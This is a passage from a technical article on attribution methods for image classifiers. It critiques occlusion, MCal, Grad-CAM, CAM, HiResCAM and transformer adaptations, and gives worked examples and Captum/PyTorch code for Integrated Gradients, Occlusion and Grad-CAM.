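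RISE does nothing about the out-of-distribution objection, and may make it worse, since it hides about half the image each time. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* tries to repair both RISE and occlusion by giving each masked image a weight for how normal it looks. For occlusion, the printed formula applies the weight $s$ only to the output on the masked image:

$$F(x) - s\,F(x_{\setminus p})$$

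An abnormal image with $s$ near 0 would then count as a complete loss of the output, which is the opposite of what a correction should do. The weight should presumably multiply the whole difference.

### Correcting the output instead

Sridhar and colleagues correct the logits without changing the image or the network. Their method, MCal, replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$. They fit the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the network's original prediction on the unmasked input. This fitting problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. They recommend a separate correction for each fraction of the input covered.

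They measured the bias by how much masking changed how often the network predicted each class. On medical images, texts and tables, MCal often reduced this change more than retraining the network or changing its architecture did. They take this as a sign that missingness bias is often superficial.

The training target is a little odd, since the label is still "tumour" even when the mask hides the tumour. MCal receives only the logits and can't recover hidden evidence, so it can only learn to favour the classes that masking makes too rare. That is close to what the bias measure captures, but it doesn't guarantee a better score for any particular region. More direct evidence for the correction is that LIME and SHAP gave better rankings on the brain scans after it was applied.

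For occlusion, part of the correction cancels. If the same $W$ and $b$ apply to the intact and the masked image, the difference in logits becomes

$$(Wz + b) - (Wz_{\setminus p} + b) = W(z - z_{\setminus p}),$$

where $z_{\setminus p}$ are the logits with the window covered. The vector $b$, which would raise or lower a class across the board, has no effect on a map made from logits. Only $W$ can change it, and for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet $W$ has a million entries. Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting when there are many classes and suggest a diagonal matrix, which has one entry per class. A diagonal matrix would multiply all the window scores for a class by the same number and leave their ranking as it was, unless the sign changed. To change the ranking, an occlusion map would need the full matrix, corrections that vary with the fraction covered, or probabilities in place of logits.

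## What does Grad-CAM show?

Grad-CAM works with the activations of one convolutional layer, usually the last. It leaves the image unchanged, whereas occlusion has to replace the pixels it covers.

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of its input, so each filter's feature map keeps the layout of the image. Filters in early layers respond to simple patterns like edges, and those in late layers to more complex ones like parts of objects. Some networks, such as VGG-16, then have fully connected layers, which mix all the positions and lose the layout. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju and colleagues therefore chose the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between high-level content and spatial detail. When they tried shallower layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, the Grad-CAM maps became progressively worse at locating the object.

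### From gradients to a heat map

Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and let each feature map have $Z$ cells. The first step is to compute the gradient of the class logit $F$ with respect to every activation. The second step averages this gradient over the cells of each map, which gives one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

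The third step adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and the fourth applies a ReLU to the result:

$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Finally, bilinear interpolation enlarges this small grid to the size of the image, and the program rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 for display. Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

Here is an example with two channels of 2 by 2 cells:

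$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the network averages each map and computes the class score as 8 times the first average minus 4 times the second. The averages are 1.5 and 1.25, so the score is $12 - 5 = 7$. Raising any cell of $A^1$ by 1 raises its average by ¼ and the score by 2, so the gradient is 2 in every cell of the first channel. In the second it is −1. Averaging equal numbers changes nothing, so $\alpha_1 = 2$ and $\alpha_2 = -1$, and the weighted sum is

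$$2A^1 - A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & -4 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{which the ReLU turns into} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top-left cell is the brightest. The top-right cell, where the second channel is strongly active, is evidence against the class and comes out blank.

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because they wanted only the regions that support the class, and expected negative cells to belong to other objects in the picture. They tested this by drawing a box around the largest bright region and comparing it with the labelled object. Without the ReLU, the localisation error rose from 59.7% to 75.0%. To see the evidence against a class, one can reverse the sign of the gradients, which in the example leaves a 4 in the top-right cell and zeros elsewhere. (Captum omits the ReLU unless the user asks for it.)

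### Class activation mapping

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced *class activation mapping* (CAM) for the architecture used in the example. After the last convolutional layer, this architecture averages each feature map to a single number (*global average pooling*), and one fully connected layer computes the class scores from these averages. The CAM map is $\sum_k w_k A^k$, where $w_k$ is the weight that connects channel $k$ to the class.

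Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM here. The gradient in every cell of channel $k$ is $w_k/Z$, so $\alpha_k$ is also $w_k/Z$, and rescaling the map removes the constant $1/Z$. In the example, CAM gives $8A^1 - 4A^2$, which is four times the weighted sum above.

Unlike Grad-CAM, CAM can't explain a network without this ending. Using CAM on VGG-16 means replacing the fully connected layers and retraining, which raised the classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM works on the original VGG-16 and located objects about as well as CAM did on the altered network. For the network's top prediction, the localisation error was 56.5% with Grad-CAM and 57.2% with CAM, though CAM was slightly better when any of the top five predictions could count.

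ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets already end with the layers CAM requires, so their logits are linear in the last feature maps and saturation can't occur above those maps. Saturation can occur there in VGG-16, because three fully connected layers follow the last feature maps.

### No baseline image, and no completeness

Grad-CAM doesn't remove pixels, so the user doesn't have to choose a baseline image. But multiplying an activation by a gradient estimates how the class score would change if the activation went to zero, just as gradient times input does for pixels. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* treats Grad-CAM as a first-order approximation that starts from all-zero feature maps. These seem a reasonable baseline because they mean that no filter has detected anything, although there may be no image that produces them.

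The scores do not satisfy completeness. The four cells in the example sum to 7, the class score, before the ReLU and to 11 after it. *GRALIS* (2026) calls the ReLU a visualisation heuristic that the axioms do not justify. The ReLU also breaks sensitivity, as *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) points out for CAM. The top-right cell scores zero even though changing it changes the output.

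*Keep CALM* also shows that two networks with identical probabilities can have different maps. Suppose the network in the example had a third channel that was always 1 in every cell, with a weight of 16 for every class. Every class score would rise by 16, which would leave the probabilities unchanged, but each cell of the map would rise by 4 before the ReLU. After rescaling, the bottom-left cell would go from 0.17 to 0.5 and the bottom-right from 0.67 to 0.8.

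Rescaling also hides how strong the evidence is. Selvaraju and colleagues slightly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about $10^{-20}$, yet the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They present this as robustness to adversarial noise. It helps a user find the dog, but a user who saw only the map couldn't tell that the network had given "boxer" almost no probability.

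### What a bright cell covers

ResNet-18 reduces a 224 by 224 pixel image to a grid of 7 by 7 cells in its last stage, so each cell stands for a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The heat map's 50,176 pixels are interpolated from only 49 numbers, which is why its shapes look smooth. VGG-16 has a finer grid of 14 by 14 cells, but even this was probably too coarse for the thin bicycles that Grad-CAM missed in one of Selvaraju and colleagues' examples.

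A cell's *receptive field*, the image region that can influence it, is much larger than the square under the cell. In the last stage of ResNet-18, the receptive field calculated from the filter sizes and strides is 435 pixels wide, which is wider than the image. A bright cell therefore shows where the activation is, but some of the evidence that caused it may lie outside the square.

In practice, pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually matter most. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) therefore improves the enlargement step by spreading each cell's value over the image as a bell-shaped blob the size of the *effective* receptive field. This assumes the blob should be centred on the cell's position in the image, which isn't always true. *FAME* (2026) traced cells in face-recognition networks back to the pixels that influenced them. In a 34-layer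 network, each cell corresponded to a fairly fixed local area. In networks with 50 and 101 layers, cells at the top of the grid were influenced by pixels at the centre of the face, so an enlarged map would highlight the wrong place.

### The original comparison with occlusion

Selvaraju and colleagues checked whether the maps were faithful by comparing them with occlusion. For 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs with labelled objects, they computed the rank correlation between each method's scores and the occlusion scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that both sets of scores had the same order, and 0 would mean that the orders were unrelated.

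| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

(*Guided Grad-CAM* multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map to add fine detail. c-MWP is another method that passes a signal back through the network.)

"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than all existing methods. Grad-CAM had a higher correlation with occlusion maps than the three other methods in the table, but 0.254 is a weak correlation. The comparison with CAM is also not quite like for like, since CAM needs a modified network. Occlusion is not a neutral reference either, because it misses redundant evidence and the mask itself can change the prediction. The correlation could be low because of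 errors in Grad-CAM or the occlusion maps, or because the two methods measure different things.

The human studies in the Grad-CAM paper tested Guided Grad-CAM, not the plain heat maps. In the first study, 43 online workers saw visualisations of images containing two kinds of object and had to say which one was depicted. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation. The improvement is real, but workers still often chose wrongly with Guided Grad-CAM, and guessing would give 50% if they could choose only between the two objects.

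In the second study, 54 workers compared visualisations from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16 on images that both had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favoured VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. This suggests that the pictures help people choose the better network, but they could do so without accurately showing what either network computes. Guided Grad-CAM also does badly in tests that randomise a network's weights, although plain Grad-CAM passes them.

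In a more practical demonstration, Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses. The maps suggested that it was relying on faces and hairstyles, and 78% of the doctors in the training images were men, while 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the training set, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The maps only had to suggest a hypothesis, which the retraining then supported.

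### Highlighting places the network ignores

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, object to the averaging step. Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, which treats all the cells of a feature map alike, even though the later layers may treat them differently.

The problem appears if we keep the example's feature maps but replace the averaging at the end of the network with a fully connected layer, which gives each cell its own weight. In the first channel the weights are 4 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row, and in the second they are −2 and 0. The bottom row therefore has no effect on the score, which is $4 \times 3 - 2 \times 4 = 4$.

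The gradients still average 2 and −1, so Grad-CAM produces the same map. The bottom-right cell is two thirds as bright as the brightest cell, even though changing it can't change the output.

Draelos and Carin's method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and only then adds up the channels:

$$\sum_k \frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

The table lists the cells from left to right, top row first, without the final ReLU:

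| | Average pooling | Bottom row ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Class score | 7 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM | 6, −4, 1, 4 | 6, −4, 1, 4 |
| HiResCAM | 6, −4, 1, 4 | 12, −8, 0, 0 |

For any network that ends in a single fully connected layer, the gradients are that layer's weights. The HiResCAM scores are then the terms that the layer adds up, so apart from the bias they sum to the class score. In the right-hand column, Grad-CAM's scores sum to 7, although the class score is 4. The Taylor account of Grad-CAM is therefore exact for a linear ending only when the gradient is uniform over each map or the differences cancel.

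Draelos and Carin measured the distance between each method's maps and the locations the network used. HiResCAM's distance was always 0, but only because their proof equates those locations with the HiResCAM map. In the more informative crowd-sourced comparison, workers found the Grad-CAM map bigger, smoother and more focused on the object than the HiResCAM map for most kinds of object. Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines. So Grad-CAM's map can look more convincing even though it is less faithful, at least if the network relies partly on the background.

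Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested the objection in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, using a network built so that the answer was known. They trained a variant of VGG-16 with the weights from the lower nine of the 14 rows of its last feature maps fixed at zero. The bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, therefore could not affect the output. The network still had the right class among its top five for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% without the restriction.

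They then made pictures with one animal above another of the same kind, so that the lower one was mostly in the unseen strip. The L2 norm of the Grad-CAM map inside the strip was about 22% of the norm of the whole map, compared with 0% for HiResCAM. It was about 20% for Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which set the channel weights by running altered inputs or features through the network instead of using gradients. Avoiding gradients doesn't solve the problem, because these methods also use a single weight for each feature map.

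But HiResCAM blanked out 61% of the image, far more than the 24% that couldn't affect the network's output. The blank cells have no influence on the output, but many of the pixels under them do, because those pixels also lie in the receptive fields of cells higher up. HiResCAM is exact for the cells in this kind of network, but the map is no longer exact once it is enlarged to the size of the image.

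How much the objection matters depends on the network. Draelos and Carin themselves prove that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are identical at the last layer of a ResNet, GoogLeNet or DenseNet. Someone who uses Grad-CAM on the last layer of ResNet-18 can therefore ignore the objection, but still has to consider the ReLU and the receptive fields. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) connects this family of methods with the Shapley value. At the last layer of these networks, the logit is a constant plus one term per cell, so each term is its cell's Shapley value for a baseline of zero activation.

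Elsewhere the two can differ, though sometimes only slightly. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) found negligible differences on images made from malware, and then used only Grad-CAM.

HiResCAM has no guarantee either when several fully connected layers follow, as in VGG-16. It is gradient times input applied to feature maps, so an important cell can still score zero if a later layer is saturated. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) instead applies Integrated Gradients to the feature maps. This gives a score of zero to any cell the network ignores and restores completeness, but it requires many gradient evaluations and an explicit baseline for the features, usually zero.

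### Vision transformers

Vision transformers have no convolutional feature maps, so Grad-CAM is usually adapted to use their patch tokens instead, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes in a study of breast scans. In ViT-B/16, a standard model, a 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 patch tokens of 768 numbers each. Arranging the tokens in a 14 by 14 grid gives a feature map with 768 channels, one for each position in the token, to which one applies the Grad-CAM formula.

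*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that Grad-CAM can produce very different maps for the same transformer, depending on how it is applied. One can take the "feature maps" from several places in each layer, including the attention weights, which record how strongly each token draws on the others. One can also compute the channel weights either from the gradient of the *class token*, an extra token from which the classifier makes its prediction, or from the average over the patches. For a single ViT-B/16, these choices produce well over 100 plausible maps. On a photograph of a terrier, some highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like the negative of what one would expect.

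The last layer can be a bad choice in a vision transformer, although it is the natural one in a convolutional network. After the final attention step, the patch tokens can't pass information to the class token, so they don't affect the prediction. Their gradients are zero, and a map weighted by the average of those gradients is blank. Wall and colleagues found that intermediate layers often gave more plausible maps, although a plausible map may still misrepresent the model.

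This may explain a poor result in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026). On images of silicon wafers, Grad-CAM at the last layer of a small vision transformer had a deletion score of 0.492, where lower is better. Deleting patches in random order scored 0.480. *Attention rollout*, which combines the attention weights of all the layers, scored 0.221. The paper attributes the difference to rollout's use of the transformer's own attention. But it tested Grad-CAM only at the last layer, so we don't know whether an earlier layer would also give a poor result. Grad-CAM did no better on convolutional networks (0.495 to 0.525), so the transformer may not be the main problem.

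Methods designed for transformers have since outperformed rollout on other data. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) proposes BiCAM, which shows evidence for and against a class. The paper tests each method by removing patches most-important-first and, separately, least-important-first. It subtracts the first result from the second, so a higher score is better. On ImageNet, BiCAM scored 0.382, an earlier method called AGCAM scored 0.369 and attention rollout scored 0.269.

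Papers that apply Grad-CAM to vision transformers rarely say how they adapted it. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a closely related method on these models. Only 26 justified their adaptation or cited earlier work as its basis, while 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. For a transformer's Grad-CAM map to be reproducible, the paper has to state the layer, the place within that layer, the gradient, and how the tokens were turned back into a grid.

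## How are the three methods run in PyTorch?

Captum provides each method as a Python class. The user creates an object from the model and calls its `attribute` method with an input and the index of the output class to explain. The baseline, the number of steps and most of the other choices discussed so far are arguments to that call. Most of them have defaults, some of which readers of the original papers would not expect.

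### Versions and setup

Captum 0.9.0 requires Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 or later, according to *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, the project's page on the Python Package Index. The previous release, 0.8.0, came out in 2025. Its release notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, include a fix that lets `IntegratedGradients` run fully on Apple's graphics hardware and a new way to pass options to the gradient calculation in `LayerGradCam`. They list no change to the three methods' formulas.

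PyTorch's tutorial dates from 2021, with a last update in January 2024, and a few parts of it no longer fit the library:

- It ends with Captum Insights, an interactive viewer that the project retired after 0.8.0.
- It asks for Matplotlib 3.3.4, which is older than Python 3.10. Captum's developers adapted the plotting code to newer versions of Matplotlib in release 0.7.0.
- It displays the original photograph by calling Captum's plotting function with `None` in place of the scores. The current Captum source tries to read the shape of the scores even then, so the call fails. Matplotlib's own `imshow` works.

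The rest still applies. The tutorial explains how ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet, classifies a photograph of a cat. This is a shorter version of its setup:

```python
import torch
from PIL import Image
from torchvision import models, transforms as T
from captum.attr import (IntegratedGradients, Occlusion,
                         LayerGradCam, LayerAttribution)

model = models.resnet18(weights="IMAGENET1K_V1").eval()

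crop = T.Compose([T.Resize(224), T.CenterCrop(224), T.ToTensor()])
normalize = T.Normalize(mean=[0.485, 0.456, 0.406],
                        std=[0.229, 0.224, 0.225])

photo = crop(Image.open("cat.jpg").convert("RGB"))  # values from 0 to 1
x = normalize(photo).unsqueeze(0)                   # 1 x 3 x 224 x 224
target = model(x).argmax(dim=1).item()              # predicted class
baseline = torch.zeros_like(x)
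```

The call to `eval()` matters more here than in ordinary prediction. ResNet-18 contains batch normalization layers, which in training mode rescale each image using the mean and variance of the whole batch. Integrated Gradients puts many darkened or faded copies of one image in a batch, so in training mode each copy would affect the others' outputs. In evaluation mode the layers use fixed values from training instead. (`eval()` doesn't turn gradients off, so the gradient-based methods still work.)

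### Integrated Gradients

```python
ig = IntegratedGradients(model)
ig_scores, delta = ig.attribute(
    x, baselines=baseline, target=target, n_steps=200,
    internal_batch_size=20, return_convergence_delta=True)

with torch.no_grad():
    change = (model(x) - model(baseline))[0, target]
print(delta.item() / change.item())                 # relative error of the sum
```

The result `ig_scores` has the same shape as the input, with one score per pixel per colour channel. If the user leaves out `baselines`, Captum uses zeros.

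`n_steps` is the number of points on the path. The default is 50, and the tutorial uses 200. `method` selects the rule for placing and weighting these points. The default is `gausslegendre`, and the alternatives are `riemann_left`, `riemann_right`, `riemann_middle` and `riemann_trapezoid`. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend `riemann_trapezoid` for ReLU networks.

Users often run out of memory with Integrated Gradients. Captum makes one copy of the input for each step and, unless the user sets `internal_batch_size`, sends all the copies through the network as a single batch. With 200 steps, the copies take only about 120 MB, but PyTorch also has to keep the forward pass's activations for the backward pass. In ResNet-18, the output of the first convolutional layer alone takes about 640 MB.

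With `internal_batch_size=20`, Captum processes ten batches of 20 copies and adds up the results. The scores are the same apart from rounding. Smaller batches take longer, so Captum's *FAQ* recommends the largest batch that fits in memory. Reducing `n_steps` also saves memory but makes the approximation less accurate.

Turning gradients off doesn't fix memory errors with Integrated Gradients, because the method needs gradients to work. In *Gradient memory Issue*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, a user ran out of memory on a 16 GB graphics card and put the calculation inside `torch.no_grad()`, which normally stops PyTorch from storing activations. This made no difference, and the reply suggested using `internal_batch_size`.

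`multiply_by_inputs` is a constructor argument, as in `IntegratedGradients(model, multiply_by_inputs=False)`, and is `True` by default. Setting it to `False` omits the factor $x_i - x'_i$ and returns the average gradient along the path. For the hand-worked network at $(3, 1)$, the scores would be ½ and −½ instead of 1.5 and −0.5. Ancona and colleagues call such scores local attributions, and they don't satisfy completeness.

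For text, Captum provides `LayerIntegratedGradients`, because a language model's input is a list of token numbers and differentiating with respect to those makes no sense. The user applies this class to the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector. Adding up the scores within a vector gives one score per token.

### What to do about a large convergence delta

With `return_convergence_delta=True`, Captum also returns the convergence delta,

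$$\delta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i - \big(F(x) - F(x')\big),$$

with one value for each image in the batch. It is in the units of the output, so its size means little without the total. A delta of 0.1 is negligible if the logit rose by 15 between the baseline and the input, but serious if it rose by 0.5. That is why the code above divides by the change in output. If the change is itself close to zero, the ratio is useless, and the delta has to be compared with the size of the individual scores instead.

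The example on Captum's package page has a delta of about 0.0000002, which could lead users to expect a delta this small from other networks. The example network has three inputs and no bias terms in its hidden layer, and the baseline is zero. Scaling the input up from zero therefore scales every ReLU's input by the same factor, so no ReLU switches on or off along the path. The gradient is constant and even one step would be enough, whereas in ResNet-18 the gradient changes along the path.

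Captum's documentation recommends increasing `n_steps` if the delta is large. A sensible procedure is to double it until the ratio is below the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues aim for, then double it once more to check that the scores have stopped changing. This check is necessary because errors in individual pixels' scores can cancel in the sum.

Sometimes taking more steps doesn't reduce the delta. If the model is in training mode, the delta compares outputs from batches with different statistics, and dropout, if the network uses it, makes the outputs random. With `multiply_by_inputs=False`, Captum still computes a delta on request, but it compares a sum of average gradients with a change in output. In the hand-worked network, that delta would be −1 even if the integral were exact.

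### Occlusion

```python
occ_scores = Occlusion(model).attribute(
    x, baselines=baseline, target=target,
    sliding_window_shapes=(3, 15, 15), strides=(3, 8, 8),
    perturbations_per_eval=56)
occ_map = occ_scores[0, 0]                          # 224 x 224
```

`sliding_window_shapes` has no default and sets the window's size in every dimension except the batch. `(3, 15, 15)` covers all three colour channels of a 15×15-pixel square. `(1, 15, 15)` would cover one channel at a time and need three times as many runs.

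The window covers all three channels, so each channel gets the same score and the last line of the code takes only the first. Summing the channels, which is correct for Integrated Gradients, would give three times the actual drop in the logit.

`strides` gives the step size in each dimension. Along each side of the image, Captum uses

$$\left\lceil \frac{224 - 15}{8} \right\rceil + 1 = \lceil 26.125 \rceil + 1 = 28$$

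positions, which makes $28^2 = 784$ windows. The last position starts 216 pixels from the edge and has room for only 8 pixels, so Captum cuts that window off. A window 16 pixels wide would fit exactly, with 27 positions per side and 729 windows in total.

If the user leaves out `strides`, the window moves one pixel at a time. There are then 210 positions per side and 44,100 windows.

`perturbations_per_eval` sets how many occluded copies go through the network together. The default of 1 requires 784 separate calls and leaves most of a graphics card idle. Setting it to 56 reduces this to 14 calls without changing the scores. Captum runs occlusion without gradients, so PyTorch doesn't store activations for a backward pass, and larger batches fit in memory than with Integrated Gradients. Even so, a user in another forum thread, *Tensor.cuda() takes ~2 seconds*, reports that 100 occlusions per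 batch took about 23 GB with VGG16, a much larger network.

Captum can also cover regions that aren't rectangular. Its `Occlusion` class is a special case of `FeatureAblation`, which accepts a `feature_mask`, an array that assigns each pixel to a numbered group. Captum replaces one group at a time, so a user who has an outline of the cat's ears can cover exactly the ears.

### Grad-CAM

```python
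cam = LayerGradCam(model, model.layer3[1].conv2)
cam_scores = cam.attribute(x, target=target,
                           relu_attributions=True)  # 1 x 1 x 14 x 14
cam_map = LayerAttribution.interpolate(
    cam_scores, (224, 224), interpolate_mode="bilinear")
```

Grad-CAM takes no baseline, but the user has to choose a layer. ResNet-18 has four stages, `layer1` to `layer4`, with two blocks in each. The tutorial uses the second convolution in the second block of stage 3, which has a 14 by 14 grid. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer, which is in stage 4 and has a 7 by 7 grid. Captum's *attribution algorithms* also describes the last convolutional layer as the usual choice, but allows any layer whose grid lines up with the image. The tutorial doesn't explain why it uses an earlier layer. The finer grid gives a more detailed map, but the features are less specific to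 a class.

The choice of layer within the stage matters too. After `conv2`, each block applies batch normalization, adds its own input to the result, and applies a ReLU. The activations at `conv2` come before these steps, so they can be negative, and a channel whose weight and activation are both negative brightens the map. Zero also doesn't have its usual meaning of "nothing detected" at `conv2`, because batch normalization shifts the values afterwards.

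To get the map that coincides with class activation mapping, one should use the output of the whole last stage:

```python
cam = LayerGradCam(model, model.layer4)             # 7 x 7 grid
```

These feature maps go directly into the global average pooling and the final linear layer. The output of the last `conv2` in stage 4 goes through a ReLU first, which can pass the gradient in some cells and block it in others.

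`relu_attributions` is off by default, so the scores keep their sign. According to Captum's documentation, setting `relu_attributions=True` or displaying only the positive scores matches the original method.

Applying the ReLU before enlarging the grid can give a different map from applying it afterwards if the interpolation is smooth. Halfway between a cell of 4 and a cell of −4, the interpolated score is 0. If the ReLU comes first, the cells are 4 and 0 and the halfway score is 2, so the bright region is larger.

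`LayerAttribution.interpolate` enlarges the map. Its default mode, `nearest`, copies each cell of the 14 by 14 map into a square of 16 by 16 pixels. The code above uses bilinear interpolation, as in the original method. The blocky `nearest` version looks worse, but makes it obvious how few numbers the map contains.

### The cost for one image

Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists how many passes through the network each method needs. Integrated Gradients needs one forward and one backward pass per step for each image, while Grad-CAM needs one of each per image. The number of passes for occlusion depends on the number of windows, although the matrix gives it as the number of features, which would be 150,528 here.

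| Method | Settings | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 50 steps (default) | 50 | 50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 200 steps (tutorial) | 200 | 200 |
| Occlusion | 60-pixel window, stride 50 | 26 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 15-pixel window, stride 8 (tutorial) | 785 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 15-pixel window, stride 1 (default) | 44,101 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | Any layer | 1 | 1, down to the chosen layer |

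(The figures for occlusion include one pass on the intact image. The convergence delta adds two forward passes to Integrated Gradients.)

A backward pass that computes gradients only for the input takes roughly as much arithmetic as a forward pass. So with the settings in PyTorch's tutorial, occlusion takes about twice as much computation as Integrated Gradients, and both take hundreds of times as much as Grad-CAM. The tutorial says Integrated Gradients should take a minute or two but doesn't name the hardware.

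The difference hardly matters for one photograph, but for a test set of 10,000 images, occlusion needs nearly eight million forward passes and Grad-CAM needs 10,000. A coarse occlusion map takes far fewer passes than a fine one. The 60-pixel window in the table comes from Captum's *Model Interpretation for Pretrained Deep Learning Models*, a notebook that explains ResNet-18's prediction of "goose" for a photograph of a swan. The notebook uses the larger window to check the map from the smaller one, which adds only about 3% to the number of forward passes.

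### A baseline of zero is grey

In the same notebook, the baselines for Integrated Gradients and occlusion are both grey, since both are zero and go into the same network with the same preprocessing. The notebook correctly describes the occlusion baseline as a grey patch but wrongly describes the Integrated Gradients baseline as a black image.

The confusion comes from normalization. ImageNet models expect each colour value $v$, which runs from 0 to 1, in the form $(v - \text{mean})/\text{std}$. The value 0 after this step corresponds to $v = \text{mean}$, which is the average colour of ImageNet photographs, a slightly warm grey. On the usual scale from 0 to 255 it is about (124, 116, 104). Black is $v = 0$, which becomes

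$$\frac{0 - 0.485}{0.229} \approx -2.12, \qquad \frac{0 - 0.456}{0.224} \approx -2.04, \qquad \frac{0 - 0.406}{0.225} \approx -1.80$$

in the red, green and blue channels. Someone who wants the black image that Sundararajan and colleagues propose therefore has to make it explicitly:

```python
black = normalize(torch.zeros(3, 224, 224)).unsqueeze(0)
ig_black = ig.attribute(x, baselines=black, target=target,
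                        n_steps=200, internal_batch_size=20)
```

The user can't tell from the output that the baseline is wrong. The convergence delta can still be tiny, because the scores correctly add up to the difference between the model's output for the input image and its output for a grey image.

A safer arrangement is to make the normalization part of the model:

```python
full_model = torch.nn.Sequential(normalize, model).eval()
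ig_full = IntegratedGradients(full_model).attribute(
    photo.unsqueeze(0), target=target,
    n_steps=200, internal_batch_size=20)
```

The input now runs from 0 to 1, so the default baseline of 0 is black. With matching baselines, the two arrangements give the same Integrated Gradients scores apart from rounding, because normalization only shifts and rescales each colour value and the method satisfies affine scale invariance. Occlusion scores are also unaffected, since occlusion uses only the model's outputs.

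### Logits and probabilities

PyTorch's tutorial applies softmax to the model's output to print the predicted class and its probability, but passes the original model, without softmax, to Captum. ResNet-18 in torchvision returns logits, so all the scores explain the logit, although the tutorial's description of the chosen output as the model's "confidence" could easily suggest that they explain the probability. In Captum's notebook, a probability of 0.457 for "goose" appears right above the Integrated Gradients scores, but those scores add up to a difference in logits, not to 0.457 minus the probability at the baseline.

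Captum accepts any function in place of the model, so explaining the probability takes one more line:

```python
def probability(inputs):
    return model(inputs).softmax(dim=1)

ig_prob = IntegratedGradients(probability).attribute(
    x, baselines=baseline, target=target,
    n_steps=200, internal_batch_size=20)
```

The same function works with `Occlusion`, and with `LayerGradCam` if the user still passes the layer separately.

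When the network is confident, occlusion scores can differ greatly depending on whether they are computed from the logit or the probability. Suppose there are two classes, the logit for "cat" is 10 above the other, and covering the face lowers it by 3. The logit score is 3, but the probability score is only 0.0009, because the probability falls from 0.99995 to 0.9991. The logit score shows that the face provides evidence for "cat", even though the network would be almost as sure without it.

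For Grad-CAM, softmax changes what the map compares. The gradient of the probability with respect to an activation $A$ is

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial A} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial A} - \sum_{k=1}^{C} P_k\,\frac{\partial F_k}{\partial A}\right).$$

The factor $P_c$ is the same for every cell, so rescaling removes it. The bracket is the gradient of the class's own logit minus a weighted average of all the classes' logit gradients, so a channel that raises every logit equally contributes nothing. This solves the problem described earlier for class activation maps, where two networks with identical probabilities could have different maps. But if the network is nearly certain of the class, the average consists almost entirely of that class's own gradient, and the bracket is close to zero.

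A third option is to explain the difference between two logits. In ImageNet, "tabby" and "tiger cat" are neighbouring classes, numbers 281 and 282, and a user may want to know why the network preferred one of them:

```python
def tiger_cat_minus_tabby(inputs):
    logits = model(inputs)
    return logits[:, 282] - logits[:, 281]
```

This function returns one number per image, so `attribute` needs no `target`. Features that raise both logits equally, perhaps whiskers, cancel out. Integrated Gradients is linear, so its scores for the difference are the "tiger cat" scores minus the "tabby" scores.

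### What the plotting function changes

The tutorial draws its heat maps with `visualize_image_attr` and a companion function for several panels. Both functions process the scores in ways that affect what a reader sees. According to its source code, Captum first adds up the colour channels, so a pixel with scores of 3, −2 and −1 in red, green and blue sums to zero and appears blank.

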